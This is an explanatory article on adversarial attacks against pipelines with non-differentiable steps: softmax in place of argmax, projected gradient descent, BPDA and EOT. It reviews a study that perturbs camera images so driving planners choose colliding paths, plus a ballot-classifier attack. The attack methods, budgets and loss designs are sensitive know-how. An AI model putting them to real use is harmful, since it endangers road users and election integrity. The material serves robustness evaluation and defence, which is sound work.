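# Attacking processing pipelines through differentiable copies: softmax in place of argmax and projected gradient descent

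## How a smooth copy of a system lets an attacker search for the worst input

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to cause an automated system to make a mistake. The best-known examples are photographs. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, can make an image classifier confidently give the wrong label. Researchers have found the same weakness in systems that handle sound, text and software files.

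Most of this research concerns a single neural network. A network is composed of mostly smooth functions, so an attacker who has a copy can compute how a small change in each input value affects the output, and use this to adjust the input until the network makes a mistake. Systems in use are usually pipelines, which turn a raw input into a decision through a series of steps, some learned from data and some written by hand. A pipeline may round a number, count the points inside a box, look up a stored record or, as some driving planners do, score a fixed list of paths and take the best one. A small change in the input usually leaves the result of such a step unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which changes lead towards a mistake. Attackers usually get around this by rebuilding the pipeline with smooth substitutes for those steps, searching for a harmful input on the rebuilt version, and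 then trying that input on the real system.

### The attacker's problem

Write x for the input, f for the system and L for the loss, a number that grows as the system's answer gets worse for its owner. The attacker may add a change δ to the input, and a perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. Work on images mostly uses the simplest limit, under which no pixel may move by more than ε. The attacker wants

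max L(f(x + δ)) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common budget is 8/255 (about 0.031), or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

A white-box attacker knows the system's design and parameters. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend this assumption on the principle, held by cryptographers since the 1880s, that a defence should still work when the enemy knows how it works. This knowledge lets the attacker compute the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. A small photograph has tens of thousands of input values, so trying changes at random would take far too long. The gradient gives the best direction for all of them in one computation.

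Backpropagation, the algorithm behind that computation, works backward from the output and multiplies the derivatives of the steps along each path. If one derivative is zero, the whole product is zero, so no gradient reaches the earlier steps along that path. The hard steps of a pipeline have such zero derivatives. Argmax, for example, returns the position of the largest score. Given the scores 2.0, 1.5 and 0, it returns the first position, and it still does if the second score rises to 1.99. Once the second score passes 2.0, it returns the second position. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at ties, where it does not exist. Rounding behaves the same way, since 2.1 and 2.4 both become 2, and so does counting, since the number of points in a box changes only when a point crosses the boundary. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library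 of smooth substitutes, gives comparison, indexing and sorting as further examples.

A zero gradient is also ambiguous. It can occur at a true maximum of the loss, where no small change helps the attacker, but here it occurs in a flat region that may end very close by.

### Softmax as a smooth argmax

The standard substitute, or relaxation, for argmax is the softmax function. It turns a list of scores s into positive weights that sum to one:

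p_v = exp(β s_v) / Σ_u exp(β s_u).

The number β is the sharpness. With a small β the weights spread over all the options, and as β grows the largest score takes nearly all of the weight. (The name misleads a little. The function softens argmax rather than max, and Paulus and colleagues note that "softargmax" would be more accurate.) If option v leads to output y_v, the hard pipeline returns the y of the winner, while the soft pipeline returns the weighted average

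ŷ = Σ_v p_v y_v.

A similar relaxation works for comparisons and counts. The test "is z above c?" becomes the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + exp(−β(z − c))), and a count becomes a sum of these functions, one for each item.

The derivative of ŷ takes two lines. Raising the score s_v raises its own weight at the rate β p_v (1 − p_v) and lowers every other weight p_u at the rate β p_v p_u. Multiply each rate by the matching output, add up, and the result is

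∂ŷ/∂s_v = β p_v (y_v − ŷ).

A small change in an option's score therefore affects the system's output if the option already carries some weight and its own output differs from the current average. If the option's weight is one in a billion, the change has almost no effect, however extreme the option's output.

Suppose the scores 2.0, 1.5 and 0 correspond to the outputs 10, 20 and 30. The hard output is 10. For an attacker who wants to raise the output, the derivative with respect to the second-highest score matters most.

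| Sharpness β | Weight on the runner-up | Soft output ŷ | Derivative for the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 15.04 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 11.86 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 10.07 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.00 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

At β = 1 the copy returns 15, an answer that the real pipeline never gives. At β = 50 it matches the real answer to nine decimal places, but its derivative is almost zero. Raising β brings the copy closer to argmax but eventually makes the gradient too small to be useful. The derivative first rises, because β is a factor in its formula, and then collapses once the runner-up's weight falls faster than β grows. A very sharp softmax still has a slope, but only in a narrow band of scores around a tie. At β = 50, if the first two scores tie at 2.0, the derivative is 125, and the runner-up's weight goes from 1% to 99% while its score moves by only 0.18. An attacker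 who starts outside that band gets a gradient close to zero.

Computer arithmetic makes the lower end of the table worse than the algebra alone would give. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes how standard software loses the gradient. The software first subtracts the largest score from all the scores, so the winner contributes exactly 1 to the denominator and the other scores together contribute e^(−m), where m is the winner's margin. Once e^(−m) is too small to change 1 when added to it, the winner's weight becomes exactly 1 and the gradient for its score becomes exactly 0. This happens at a margin of about 5.5 in bf16, a common 16-bit format, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit.

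The sharpness β multiplies the margin. In the example the winner leads by 0.5, so β = 10 gives a margin of 5, just inside the 16-bit limit, and β = 50 gives 25, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic to keep the winner's gradient. The losers' gradients remain nonzero up to a margin of about 88 in 32-bit. Between those two limits, the computed gradient includes the benefit of raising the second score but omits the equal benefit of lowering the first. Barron and colleagues give a rewritten softmax that keeps both, though it only restores the gradient of 7 × 10⁻⁹ and doesn't make it larger.

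### Projected gradient descent

Given a gradient, the attacker still has to search. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the natural word. Descending the negative of the loss is the same thing.)

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
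3. Move every input value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its derivative.
4. Project: bring any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then restart from a new random point, and keep the most damaging input from all the runs.

In symbols, each round is x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection.

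Suppose an input has two pixels, 0.50 and 0.30, and the three scores are 4 times the first pixel, 5 times the second pixel, and 0. The scores are again 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and the hard output is 10. The attacker wants to make the output as high as possible, using the copy with β = 1 and steps of 0.04. The budget is 0.06, so the pixels must stay within 0.44 to 0.56 and 0.24 to 0.36. If the random start is (0.51, 0.33), the derivatives of ŷ with respect to the two pixels are about −11.5 and +9.0. The step uses only their signs, so the first pixel goes down and the second goes up, to (0.47, 0.37). The projection then brings the second pixel back into its range, to 0.36. The first two scores are now 1.88 and 1.80, and the real pipeline still outputs 10. Another round gives (0.44, 0.36), with scores of 1.76 and 1.80, and the real pipeline outputs 20.

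The copy's output, meanwhile, has changed little, from 15.04 at the original input to 16.26. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker could have raised it to at most 16.06, which is almost as high, but the real pipeline would still have output 10. The copy is useful here for finding which direction to move the input, but its output doesn't reliably show whether the attack has worked.

Because the attack uses only the sign of each derivative, a derivative of 7 × 10⁻⁹ produces the same step as one of 1.73. A tiny gradient therefore does no harm unless larger terms outweigh it or it rounds to zero. If the attacker had used β = 50 in 32-bit arithmetic, the first round would have moved only the second pixel, because rounding erases the derivative for the first score. In this toy case, the margin shrinks enough for the search to recover in the next round and succeed one step late. With a margin beyond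 88, neither pixel would have moved.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established PGD as a standard attack. Earlier attacks often took one large signed step, whereas Mądry and colleagues took many small ones. They tested whether the search tends to get stuck at poor local peaks of the loss, as one would expect with such an irregular function. For several images of digits and small objects, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no other attack relying only on gradients will do much better, though they noted that isolated higher peaks may exist that gradient methods rarely find. The experiments used ordinary networks, which are smooth nearly everywhere,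 so they don't show whether the result holds for a pipeline with an argmax in the middle.

The conjecture has worked well enough in practice that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD arguably the most widely used first-order attack. Its settings vary widely. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study of small clothing images, Durgule (2026) uses settings that are fairly typical for a small model: 20 rounds, a step of a quarter of ε, a random start and three restarts, keeping the worst result for each image. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on colour photographs, with a budget of 8/255, generally converge in under 100 or under 1,000 rounds, though they cite work that needed a million. Because readers need the settings to judge a result, Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, the manual of an attack library, ask users to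 report five: the loss, the budget, the number of rounds, the step size and whether the start was random.

### Substituting on both passes or on the way back only

In backpropagation, the forward pass runs the pipeline on the input and stores the intermediate values, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives. An attacker can use the relaxation in both passes, as in the example above. This produces a differentiable copy whose gradient is exact for the copy, which differs slightly from the real system.

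The alternative is to run the real hard step on the forward pass and use the relaxation only for the derivative on the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a re-examination of nine published defences. Later steps then receive the same values as in the deployed system, and the attacker measures the real loss. However, the gradient combines the slope of the substitute with the values of the original, so it is not the gradient of any single function. Individual steps can therefore point the wrong way, and Athalye and colleagues report that the search often needs more rounds. They still found the real forward pass necessary in several cases. Using the substitute on both passes failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

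Replacing argmax with softmax only in the backward pass eases the conflict over sharpness. The forward pass is exact for any β, so the attacker can choose β solely for its effect on the gradient. Some conflict remains, because with a very soft backward pass, options that have no realistic chance of being selected still influence the gradient.

The crudest version of the idea is the straight-through estimator, which treats the hard step on the way back as if it had done nothing at all. Its derivative is then 1, the derivative of the identity function. This makes sense where the step's output is close to its input, as when a filter removes noise from an image or a program rounds pixel values to a coarser scale. The attacker runs the image through the step, computes the gradient of everything after it, and applies that gradient directly to the original image. For an argmax the identity is no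 help: scores go in and a position comes out, and the two are different kinds of quantity. There the attacker needs the softmax derivative or something like it. (Usage varies. Paulus and colleagues say "straight-through" for any backward-only substitution.)

Either version is easy to program, and Ding and colleagues provide a wrapper that takes the hard step and its substitute in a single line. But subtle mistakes are also easy to make. Paulus and colleagues describe one that occurs when a pipeline multiplies two hard steps together. By the product rule, the gradient of the product is the slope of one step times the value of the other, plus the reverse. If both hard values are zero on the forward pass, the gradient is zero too, even though the attacker has given both steps nonzero slopes. The attacker can fix this by treating the product as one step and using a single substitute for it. Hand-written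 pipelines contain many such products, for instance wherever a yes-or-no test switches a quantity on or off.

Some defences resize or disturb the image at random before classifying it, and physical attacks face uncontrolled changes in viewpoint, lighting and sensor noise. A gradient computed from one random draw fits that draw and may point in the wrong direction for the next. In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws several random changes t, computes the gradient of the loss on t(x) for each, and steps along the mean. This mean is the gradient of the average loss over those draws. The resulting input works for most draws, but each step usually takes more computation.

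### Zero gradients without any hard step

Gradients also fail in the loss of ordinary classifiers, even where nobody has added an argmax or a rounding step. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax weight on the correct class, so it has the rounding fault described above.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives the clearest case of gradients vanishing in classifiers that had no defence. The classifiers decide from an image whether a voter has filled in the oval next to a candidate's name, and the attacker is a dishonest printer who adds faint specks to blank ovals. For two of the networks, when trained on cleanly filled or empty ovals, the gradient at PGD's first step was exactly zero on all 500 filled ovals tested, because the scores for the two classes were too far apart. One mark with a zero gradient had scores of 49.2 and −48.6. That margin of 97.8 is past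 the point near 88 where even the losing class's gradient disappears. A similar-looking mark with a margin of 36.6 still had a gradient.

The fix is to leave softmax out of the loss and use the difference between the class scores instead. One of the networks was a 20-layer model trained on a more varied set of marks. A PGD variant with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 30.4% when the loss was cross-entropy, and to zero when the loss was the score difference.

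*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect on models that others had trained to resist attack. Its remedy keeps cross-entropy but rescales the scores before each step, according to the current margin, to make the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. This amounts to choosing a new β for each image, near the top of the hump in the table above. On 14 of 15 models for small colour photographs, at a budget of 8/255, rescaling lowered the measured accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points. On the other model, accuracy fell from 79.12% to 40.12%, and the plain score difference did equally well, at 40.07%. So the fault usually changes the measured accuracy only slightly but occasionally hides most of the failures (about two thirds of them on that model), and an evaluator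 can't tell which has happened from the headline accuracy.

### What success and failure establish

If an allowed input causes a loss of 7, the worst-case loss is at least 7. PGD therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is the same as an upper bound on the system's robustness. The bound applies only to the system on which the loss was measured. If the attacker measured it on the copy, they must also run the input through the deployed system, including its hard steps, to get a bound for that system.

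A transfer attack is built on one model and run on another. The term usually refers to an attacker who lacks access to the target and trains a substitute. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) also applies it to a white-box attacker who builds a smooth surrogate because the target has no usable gradient. This broader use seems more accurate, because an input that works on the surrogate may still fail on the target even when the attacker knows the whole pipeline.

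An attack found on the copy often works on the original too. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch testing library, attacks a digit classifier that was trained to imitate another network in a way that makes its softmax saturate. Running PGD with cross-entropy directly on the classifier left its accuracy at 100%, while inputs made with the same settings on the imitated network reduced it to zero. The tutorial uses only three images, so it only demonstrates the mechanism.

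In the ballot study, by contrast, an attack that worked on digital images sometimes failed after printing. The study printed the altered ovals, scanned them and passed them through a noise-removing network before classification. The attack had modelled neither the printer's dot patterns nor the noise removal, and whether this mattered depended on the classifier. At a budget of 16/255, one small network misread every blank oval in digital form but none after printing, while a simple linear classifier misread all of them in both cases.

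A failed attack proves nothing about safety. It may mean that no harmful input exists within the budget, or that the gradient was bad. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of the latter:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to gradients do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs. It should never fail, since it could replace the input with a different one altogether.
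- Random sampling within the budget finds harmful inputs where the gradient search found none.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.

The 20-layer ballot network shows two of these at once. Under cross-entropy, its accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, and was still 64.4% when the attacker could set every pixel to any value. Carlini and colleagues add a few simple checks, such as doubling the number of rounds to see whether success still increases, and attacking the system with its defence removed, where the attack ought to succeed.

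Pintor and colleagues turned such advice into six automatic alarms. One fires when the gradient is exactly zero. Another fires when the search passed through a harmful input but returned a harmless one. They found this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, which returned the last point of the search instead of the best. The alarm that matters most for smooth copies fires when an input succeeds against the copy but fails against the deployed system. It directly measures the mismatch between the two and needs only one extra run of the deployed system for each input.

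As Pintor and colleagues say, an attack that triggers none of the alarms may still have failed, because the alarms only detect failures that someone has already catalogued. In tests by Yu and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy reduced one model's accuracy to 47.7%, and the rescaled loss reduced it only to 47.1%. AutoAttack, a battery of several attacks including one that uses no gradients, reduced it to 39.8%, even though the small gap between the first two results would normally suggest that there was little left for a stronger attack to find.

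## Driving planners that choose one path from a fixed list

In a self-driving system, the planner determines where the car will go over the next few seconds. Many recent planners are single networks that score each path in a fixed list for the current scene and select the one with the highest score. This final selection is an argmax, the only non-differentiable step between the cameras and the path. An attacker can therefore make the whole planner differentiable by replacing the argmax with a softmax.

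In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) applied an attack called DERAIL to four planners. DERAIL replaces the argmax with a softmax and uses PGD to find a faint change to the front camera's image that makes the planner choose a dangerous path.

### From camera images to a chosen path

The four planners work in much the same way. Each joins the images from the left, front and right cameras into one wide picture, which a network turns into bird's-eye-view features, a grid of numbers that describes the scene as if from above. Further networks, the scoring heads, use these features to give every candidate path τ_v a score ℓ_v. A path is a series of points, each with a position and a heading. The planner returns the highest-scoring path, and nothing checks it afterwards.

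One of the four, DiffusionDrive, has 20 candidate paths. The other three are variants of GTRS, an NVIDIA planner that Li, Yao and colleagues describe in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025). In the versions Bouzidi and colleagues attacked, GTRS-DP has 4,096 candidates and one scoring head, which imitates human drivers. GTRS-Aug has 8,192 candidates and GTRS-Dense has 16,384, and both add heads that predict collisions, departures from the road and other faults. The more recent *SparseDriveV2* (2026) builds an even denser list by combining a set of routes with a set of speed profiles.

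Some planners' lists are less fixed than Bouzidi and colleagues assume. Li and colleagues' full planner adds 100 newly generated paths to its 8,192 stored ones in every scene. DiffusionDrive reshapes its stored paths to suit the scene, as *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), a paper on a later version, explains in detail. An altered image can then change the paths as well as their scores. If anything, this makes the attack easier, because the reshaping is smooth and needs no differentiable substitute.

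### The soft path and its three losses

The differentiable copy applies the softmax average to whole paths:

τ̂ = Σ_v softmax(βℓ)_v τ_v.

Bouzidi and colleagues include the sharpness β in their theory, but the copy they describe for the GTRS planners omits it, which amounts to setting β = 1. With thousands of candidates, this makes the copy very soft. If the best of 8,192 paths scores 5 higher than every other path, it receives less than 2% of the weight, and the rest goes to paths the planner would not choose. The best path would need a lead of about 9 to receive half. A trained planner's scores are unlikely to be so even, but a lead that would give one of two paths nearly all the weight can give it very little among thousands.

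Besides the softmax, the GTRS copy also differs from the real planner in the scores it uses. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense choose a path by combining the scores from all their heads, whereas the soft path uses only the imitation scores. The attacker therefore gets no gradient from the heads that predict collisions and road departures, although those heads are smooth too and the copy could have included them. To fit the GTRS-DP copy into memory, Bouzidi and colleagues had to limit it to generating 4 new paths instead of 100 during the search, in only 5 steps.

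The attacker maximises a weighted sum of three losses on the soft path. Here x_t is the distance forward at point t, y_t is the distance to the side, Δ_t is the distance from point t to the next point, and T is the number of points.

- Forward aggression is (1/T) Σ x_t − γ Σ |y_t|. It rewards driving far ahead without swerving.
- The lateral push is (1/T) Σ |y_t| + μ max |y_t|. It rewards drifting to the side, with a bonus for the farthest point.
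- Sudden braking is −(1/(T−1)) Σ Δ_t + λ Σ (Δ_t − Δ_{t−1})². It rewards covering little ground and changing speed abruptly.

None of these formulas contains the position of another car or the edge of the road, so the attacker needs no labelled data. The attack relies on something being in the way of a car that drives too far ahead or too far to the side. The losses partly oppose one another, since the first rewards distance, which the third punishes, and punishes swerving, which the second rewards. In a test that removed one loss at a time, leaving out the braking loss raised the collision rate on three of the four planners, most clearly on GTRS-Dense, from 48.7% to 57.0%. Leaving out the forward aggression loss lowered the rate on all four, to 17.7% on GTRS-Dense.

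### Results on four planners

The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded city driving that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) introduced. In each scene the planner receives real camera images and proposes one path. A simulator then drives the car along that path for four seconds, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

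NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. All five lie between 0 and 1. Hitting another road user or leaving the drivable area sets the score to zero, and hitting a static object halves it.

Bouzidi and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and 20 rounds, starting from the unaltered image. In half of the benchmark's 136 test recordings, they changed only the front camera's image and computed a new change for every scene. They used the soft path only to compute gradients and measured the damage on the real planner, with its argmax, so the figures below hold for the deployed system, at least as the simulator models it.

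| Planner | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, DP-Attacker | Collisions, DERAIL | Off-road, no attack | Off-road, DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 17.9% | 50.7% | 3.5% | 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 7.5% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

(The conclusion of *Off the Rails* gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but that is an off-road rate.)

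For comparison, Dauner and colleagues report that a car that ignores its cameras and holds its speed and heading scores 0.21, with a collision rate of 32%. Its score is this low partly because they left out the scenes that such a car handles well. Under attack, GTRS-Aug does about as badly, at 0.22, and GTRS-DP does worse, at 0.16, while DiffusionDrive scores 0.37.

GTRS-Dense held up best. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to its several scoring heads, which would have to fail together. However, GTRS-Aug has the same kind of heads and lost 73% of its score, while GTRS-Dense lost 40%. Another possible explanation is that the attack searched in a poor direction because its incomplete copy ignores most of the heads. Rerunning the attack with the full combined score in the softmax would help to separate the two explanations.

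The search had probably not finished either. In a smaller test on GTRS-Aug, the collision rate rose from 50.6% after 20 rounds to 60.8% after 50, so the main results understate what an attacker could do with more rounds. But doubling the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 left the rate at 54.4%. This may be a natural ceiling, since some scenes have little to hit, or it may be because the losses have no specific target.

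All of these figures come from a single decision per scene. Bouzidi and colleagues describe the scoring as closed-loop, a term for tests in which the planner sees the results of its own driving and reacts, but the planner never does this in NAVSIM. *S2Planner* (2026), which also uses NAVSIM, states that the score does not measure long drives among agents that react to the car. A real car plans repeatedly and could recover from one bad path if the next image were clean. An attacker would therefore have to keep altering the images, and computing each change took one to two seconds on an ordinary graphics card. *AD²* (2026) studies attacks on driving networks in closed-loop simulation, but those attackers have no access to gradients, so its results don't show how well DERAIL would work there.

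An attacker can avoid the delay by computing a single change in advance and adding it to every frame. On a smaller set of recordings, this gave DiffusionDrive a collision rate of 34.7%, compared with 44.3% for changes fitted to each frame. On GTRS-DP the fixed change worked slightly better than the fitted ones, cutting the score by 75.6% rather than 73.8%. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this planner has a weakness common to all frames. They may be right, but the separate searches also missed something, because an attacker fitting each frame could always have used the fixed change. Either 20 rounds were too few, or a higher loss on the soft path did not always mean a lower score for the path the planner actually chose.

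### The same search with a different loss

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute DERAIL's success to its losses. They mainly compare it with DP-Attacker, which Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) designed for robot arms in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*. These robots run a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and turns it into a movement by removing a little noise at a time. A network predicts the noise to remove at each step. Differentiating through all the steps takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues attack one step at a time. They take a movement that the robot would have made, add noise to it, and use PGD to alter the camera image until the network predicts that noise badly. In a simulated task with a can, the attack lowered the robot's success rate from 92% to 2%, while random noise in the image lowered it only to 88%.

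Bouzidi and colleagues adapted this attack to the driving planners by maximising the loss on which each planner was trained. With the same budget and number of rounds as DERAIL, it caused far fewer collisions on all four planners, and it did not raise the collision rate of GTRS-Dense above its usual level. A likely reason is that the training loss also includes errors in the planner's map of the road and in its detection of other cars, which an attacker can increase without changing which path the planner chooses.

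To test this explanation, Bouzidi and colleagues built a separate loss for collisions, computed its gradient with respect to the image, and measured the cosine similarity between that gradient and the one each attack uses. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On two recordings, it averaged 0.354 and 0.502 for DERAIL, and −0.017 and −0.065 for DP-Attacker. A front camera image has over four million input values, and two random directions in a space that large would have a cosine very close to zero, so 0.35 is strong agreement. Still, the result covers only two recordings and depends on how closely the collision loss resembles DERAIL's own forward aggression.

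Bouzidi and colleagues write that DP-Attacker and DERAIL differ only in their objective, but according to their appendix, DP-Attacker also starts from a random point and runs the planner in training mode, while DERAIL does neither. The comparison therefore doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective. On GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, DP-Attacker did almost exactly as well as plain PGD on the training loss (score drops of 44.7% against 45.0%, and 16.4% against 16.8%). These two planners choose by scoring stored paths, so an attack on noise removal probably has little to exploit in them. The experiment supports the more general point that a loss on the final path does more harm than a loss on everything the network has learned.

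### Where the theory falls short

Bouzidi and colleagues also argue mathematically that such planners are easy to attack. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast a function can change. If a score has Lipschitz constant L, moving the features by a distance d changes the score by at most L·d.

Suppose the chosen path scores m higher than a dangerous one. In the worst case, moving the features by a distance d lowers the first score by L·d and raises the second by L·d. This closes the gap by 2L·d, so the planner can't switch to the dangerous path unless d is at least m/(2L). With a margin of 0.5 and L = 10, for example, the features must move by at least 0.025.

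*Off the Rails* incorrectly states the reverse, that any change larger than m/(2L) is sufficient for a switch. The features could move by 0.03, or by 3, in a direction that has no effect on either score. The proof wrongly assumes that both scores move as far as possible in opposite directions. A corollary repeats the error by giving the pixel budget needed for a switch as *at most* m divided by twice the product of two Lipschitz constants, when it should be *at least* that amount.

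Defenders have long used the inequality in its correct direction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived from it a minimum size for any change that can deceive a network, and trained networks to make that minimum larger. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the standard form: the prediction cannot change as long as the perturbation is no larger than the margin divided by √2·L. (The factor is √2 instead of 2 because L here applies to all the scores together.)

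After the correction, a large Lipschitz constant only makes the guarantee weak, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues take it as evidence that a planner is fragile. They also conclude from their general theorem that the planner does not dampen small changes to the image, which the theorem can't show. The theorem only limits how far the path can move to a certain multiple of the budget, and a planner that ignored its cameras altogether would also stay within that limit. The evidence that these planners are fragile comes from the experiments.

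Bouzidi and colleagues make two further claims about the softmax. The first is that its gradient is non-zero at every finite β. This is usually true mathematically but fails in computer arithmetic when β is large, a problem the GTRS attack avoids by leaving β at 1. The second is that the gradient of the soft path points towards real switches between paths. They support this with the softmax derivative, which favours likely candidates that differ from the average path. This makes the claim plausible but does not prove it, and the claim can fail.

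### When the average of two safe paths is a crash

With a stopped car ahead, a planner might have three candidate paths: swerve 2 m to the left, swerve 2 m to the right, or drive straight into the car. The two swerves have equal scores, and the straight path scores 3 lower. The real planner picks one of the swerves and gets past. At β = 1, the copy averages the three paths, with a weight of 0.488 on each swerve and 0.024 on the straight path. The average sideways offset is 0, so the copy drives into the stopped car.

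An attacker who looked only at the copy would think the attack had already succeeded. The gradient is also misleading, because the straight path is the average, so raising its score does not move the soft path. If all three candidates go equally far forward, raising the score of the straight path, the only one that would cause a crash, does not change the forward aggression loss. The loss is already at its maximum on the copy, so the search stops there while the real car still swerves.

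Bouzidi and colleagues mention the same problem, "mode averaging", as a weakness of older planners that predict a single path directly. Scoring a list of separate paths is one way to avoid it. The softmax brings the averaging back, but only in the attacker's copy.

The attacker could remove this problem by computing the loss for each candidate first and then averaging the losses, Σ_v p_v L(τ_v), where p_v is the softmax weight. Each term then describes a path that the planner could drive. In the example, the straight path has a higher forward aggression loss than either swerve, so the gradient raises the straight path's score. The change adds almost no computation when the paths are stored in advance.

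DERAIL works despite the averaging, probably because its most effective loss is based on forward distance. A left swerve and a right swerve cancel when averaged, but a long path and a short one average to a medium path, so lengthening the average means giving more weight to the long paths. With thousands of candidates, some longer paths usually score almost as high as the winner. Bouzidi and colleagues don't report how often an image led the copy but not the real planner into danger, so the size of the mismatch is unknown.

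### Patches, and what counts as a success

An attacker who can't tamper with the camera feed might put a printed picture on a vehicle. To simulate this, Bouzidi and colleagues pasted a square patch onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 m away, in the recorded images. The patch was half the width and height of the vehicle's outline, and its pixels could take any colour. They trained one patch for each recording, using EOT over random rotations, shifts and changes of size, and tested it on the same recording.

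Averaged over the recordings, the patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and GTRS-Aug's from 2.6% to 9.1%. It had a small effect on the other two, raising GTRS-DP's rate from 9.3% to 10.7% and GTRS-Dense's from 0.7% to 2.9%. A patch of random colours changed none of the four rates by more than one percentage point. All the patches were pasted in digitally and never printed, and the ballot study described earlier found that printing and scanning can undo an attack completely.

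*Off the Rails* also reports an "attack success rate", which is much less informative because it counts an attack as successful if the planner's score falls at all. The percentages suggest that the unit is a whole recording rather than a scene, and in the results for one recording the rate is always 0 or 100%. On that recording, the random patch scored 100% on GTRS-Aug, although it lowered the driving score by only 0.01% and caused no extra collisions. It also scored 100% on DiffusionDrive. Over all the recordings, random patches succeeded by this measure between 42% and 55% of the time, and trained patches between 51% and 69%.

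Collision rates are more informative, but those for the single recording come from very few scenes, probably about a dozen, since all the percentages are multiples of one twelfth. According to the text, the random patch left collision rates unchanged on every planner, but the table shows DiffusionDrive's rising from 16.7% to 25.0%. The trained patch raised it to 33.3%. With a dozen scenes, that is one extra collision for the random patch and two for the trained patch.

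### Defences and transfer to other planners

Bouzidi and colleagues tried three simple defences on the altered images: shifting the colours, smoothing, and adding random noise. Smoothing helped DiffusionDrive most, lowering its collision rate from 44.3% to 27.2%. On the GTRS planners, no defence lowered the rate by much more than three points, and on GTRS-Dense all three raised it slightly. The attack did not account for the defences. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could differentiate through it, so 27.2% is a lower bound on the collision rate an attack can cause against that defence. The results don't include unaltered images with the defences applied, so some of the remaining collisions may come from the defences themselves.

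An attacker without access to the planner's parameters did much worse. A change computed on one GTRS planner had a modest effect on the others. For instance, the one made for GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%. Bouzidi and colleagues call such effects statistically meaningful, but the percentages fit a sample of 79 scenes, in which collisions would have risen from five to eight. They saw almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family. These planners shrink the camera images to different sizes and process them with different networks, so a pattern of pixels made for one has little effect on the other. The attacker might do better by optimising against several planners at once, which Bouzidi and colleagues propose but did not try.

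### A check after the choice

The car follows the highest-scoring path without any further check, so Bouzidi and colleagues argue for adding a safety filter. This should be a geometric check, with no learned components, that rejects any path leading into an obstacle or off the road. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already predict collisions, but with learned heads that use the same features the attacker has disturbed.

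Such checks already exist in research systems. *Mosaic* (2026), a framework that combines several planners, tests the best path for a predicted at-fault collision and tries the next best if that path fails. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) leaves the planner unchanged and corrects its commands. Five rules, including ones for stopping distance and red lights, each limit throttle, brake or steering, and the guard replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that obeys all the limits. In simulation this reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The benchmarks contain rare traffic situations rather than deliberate attacks.

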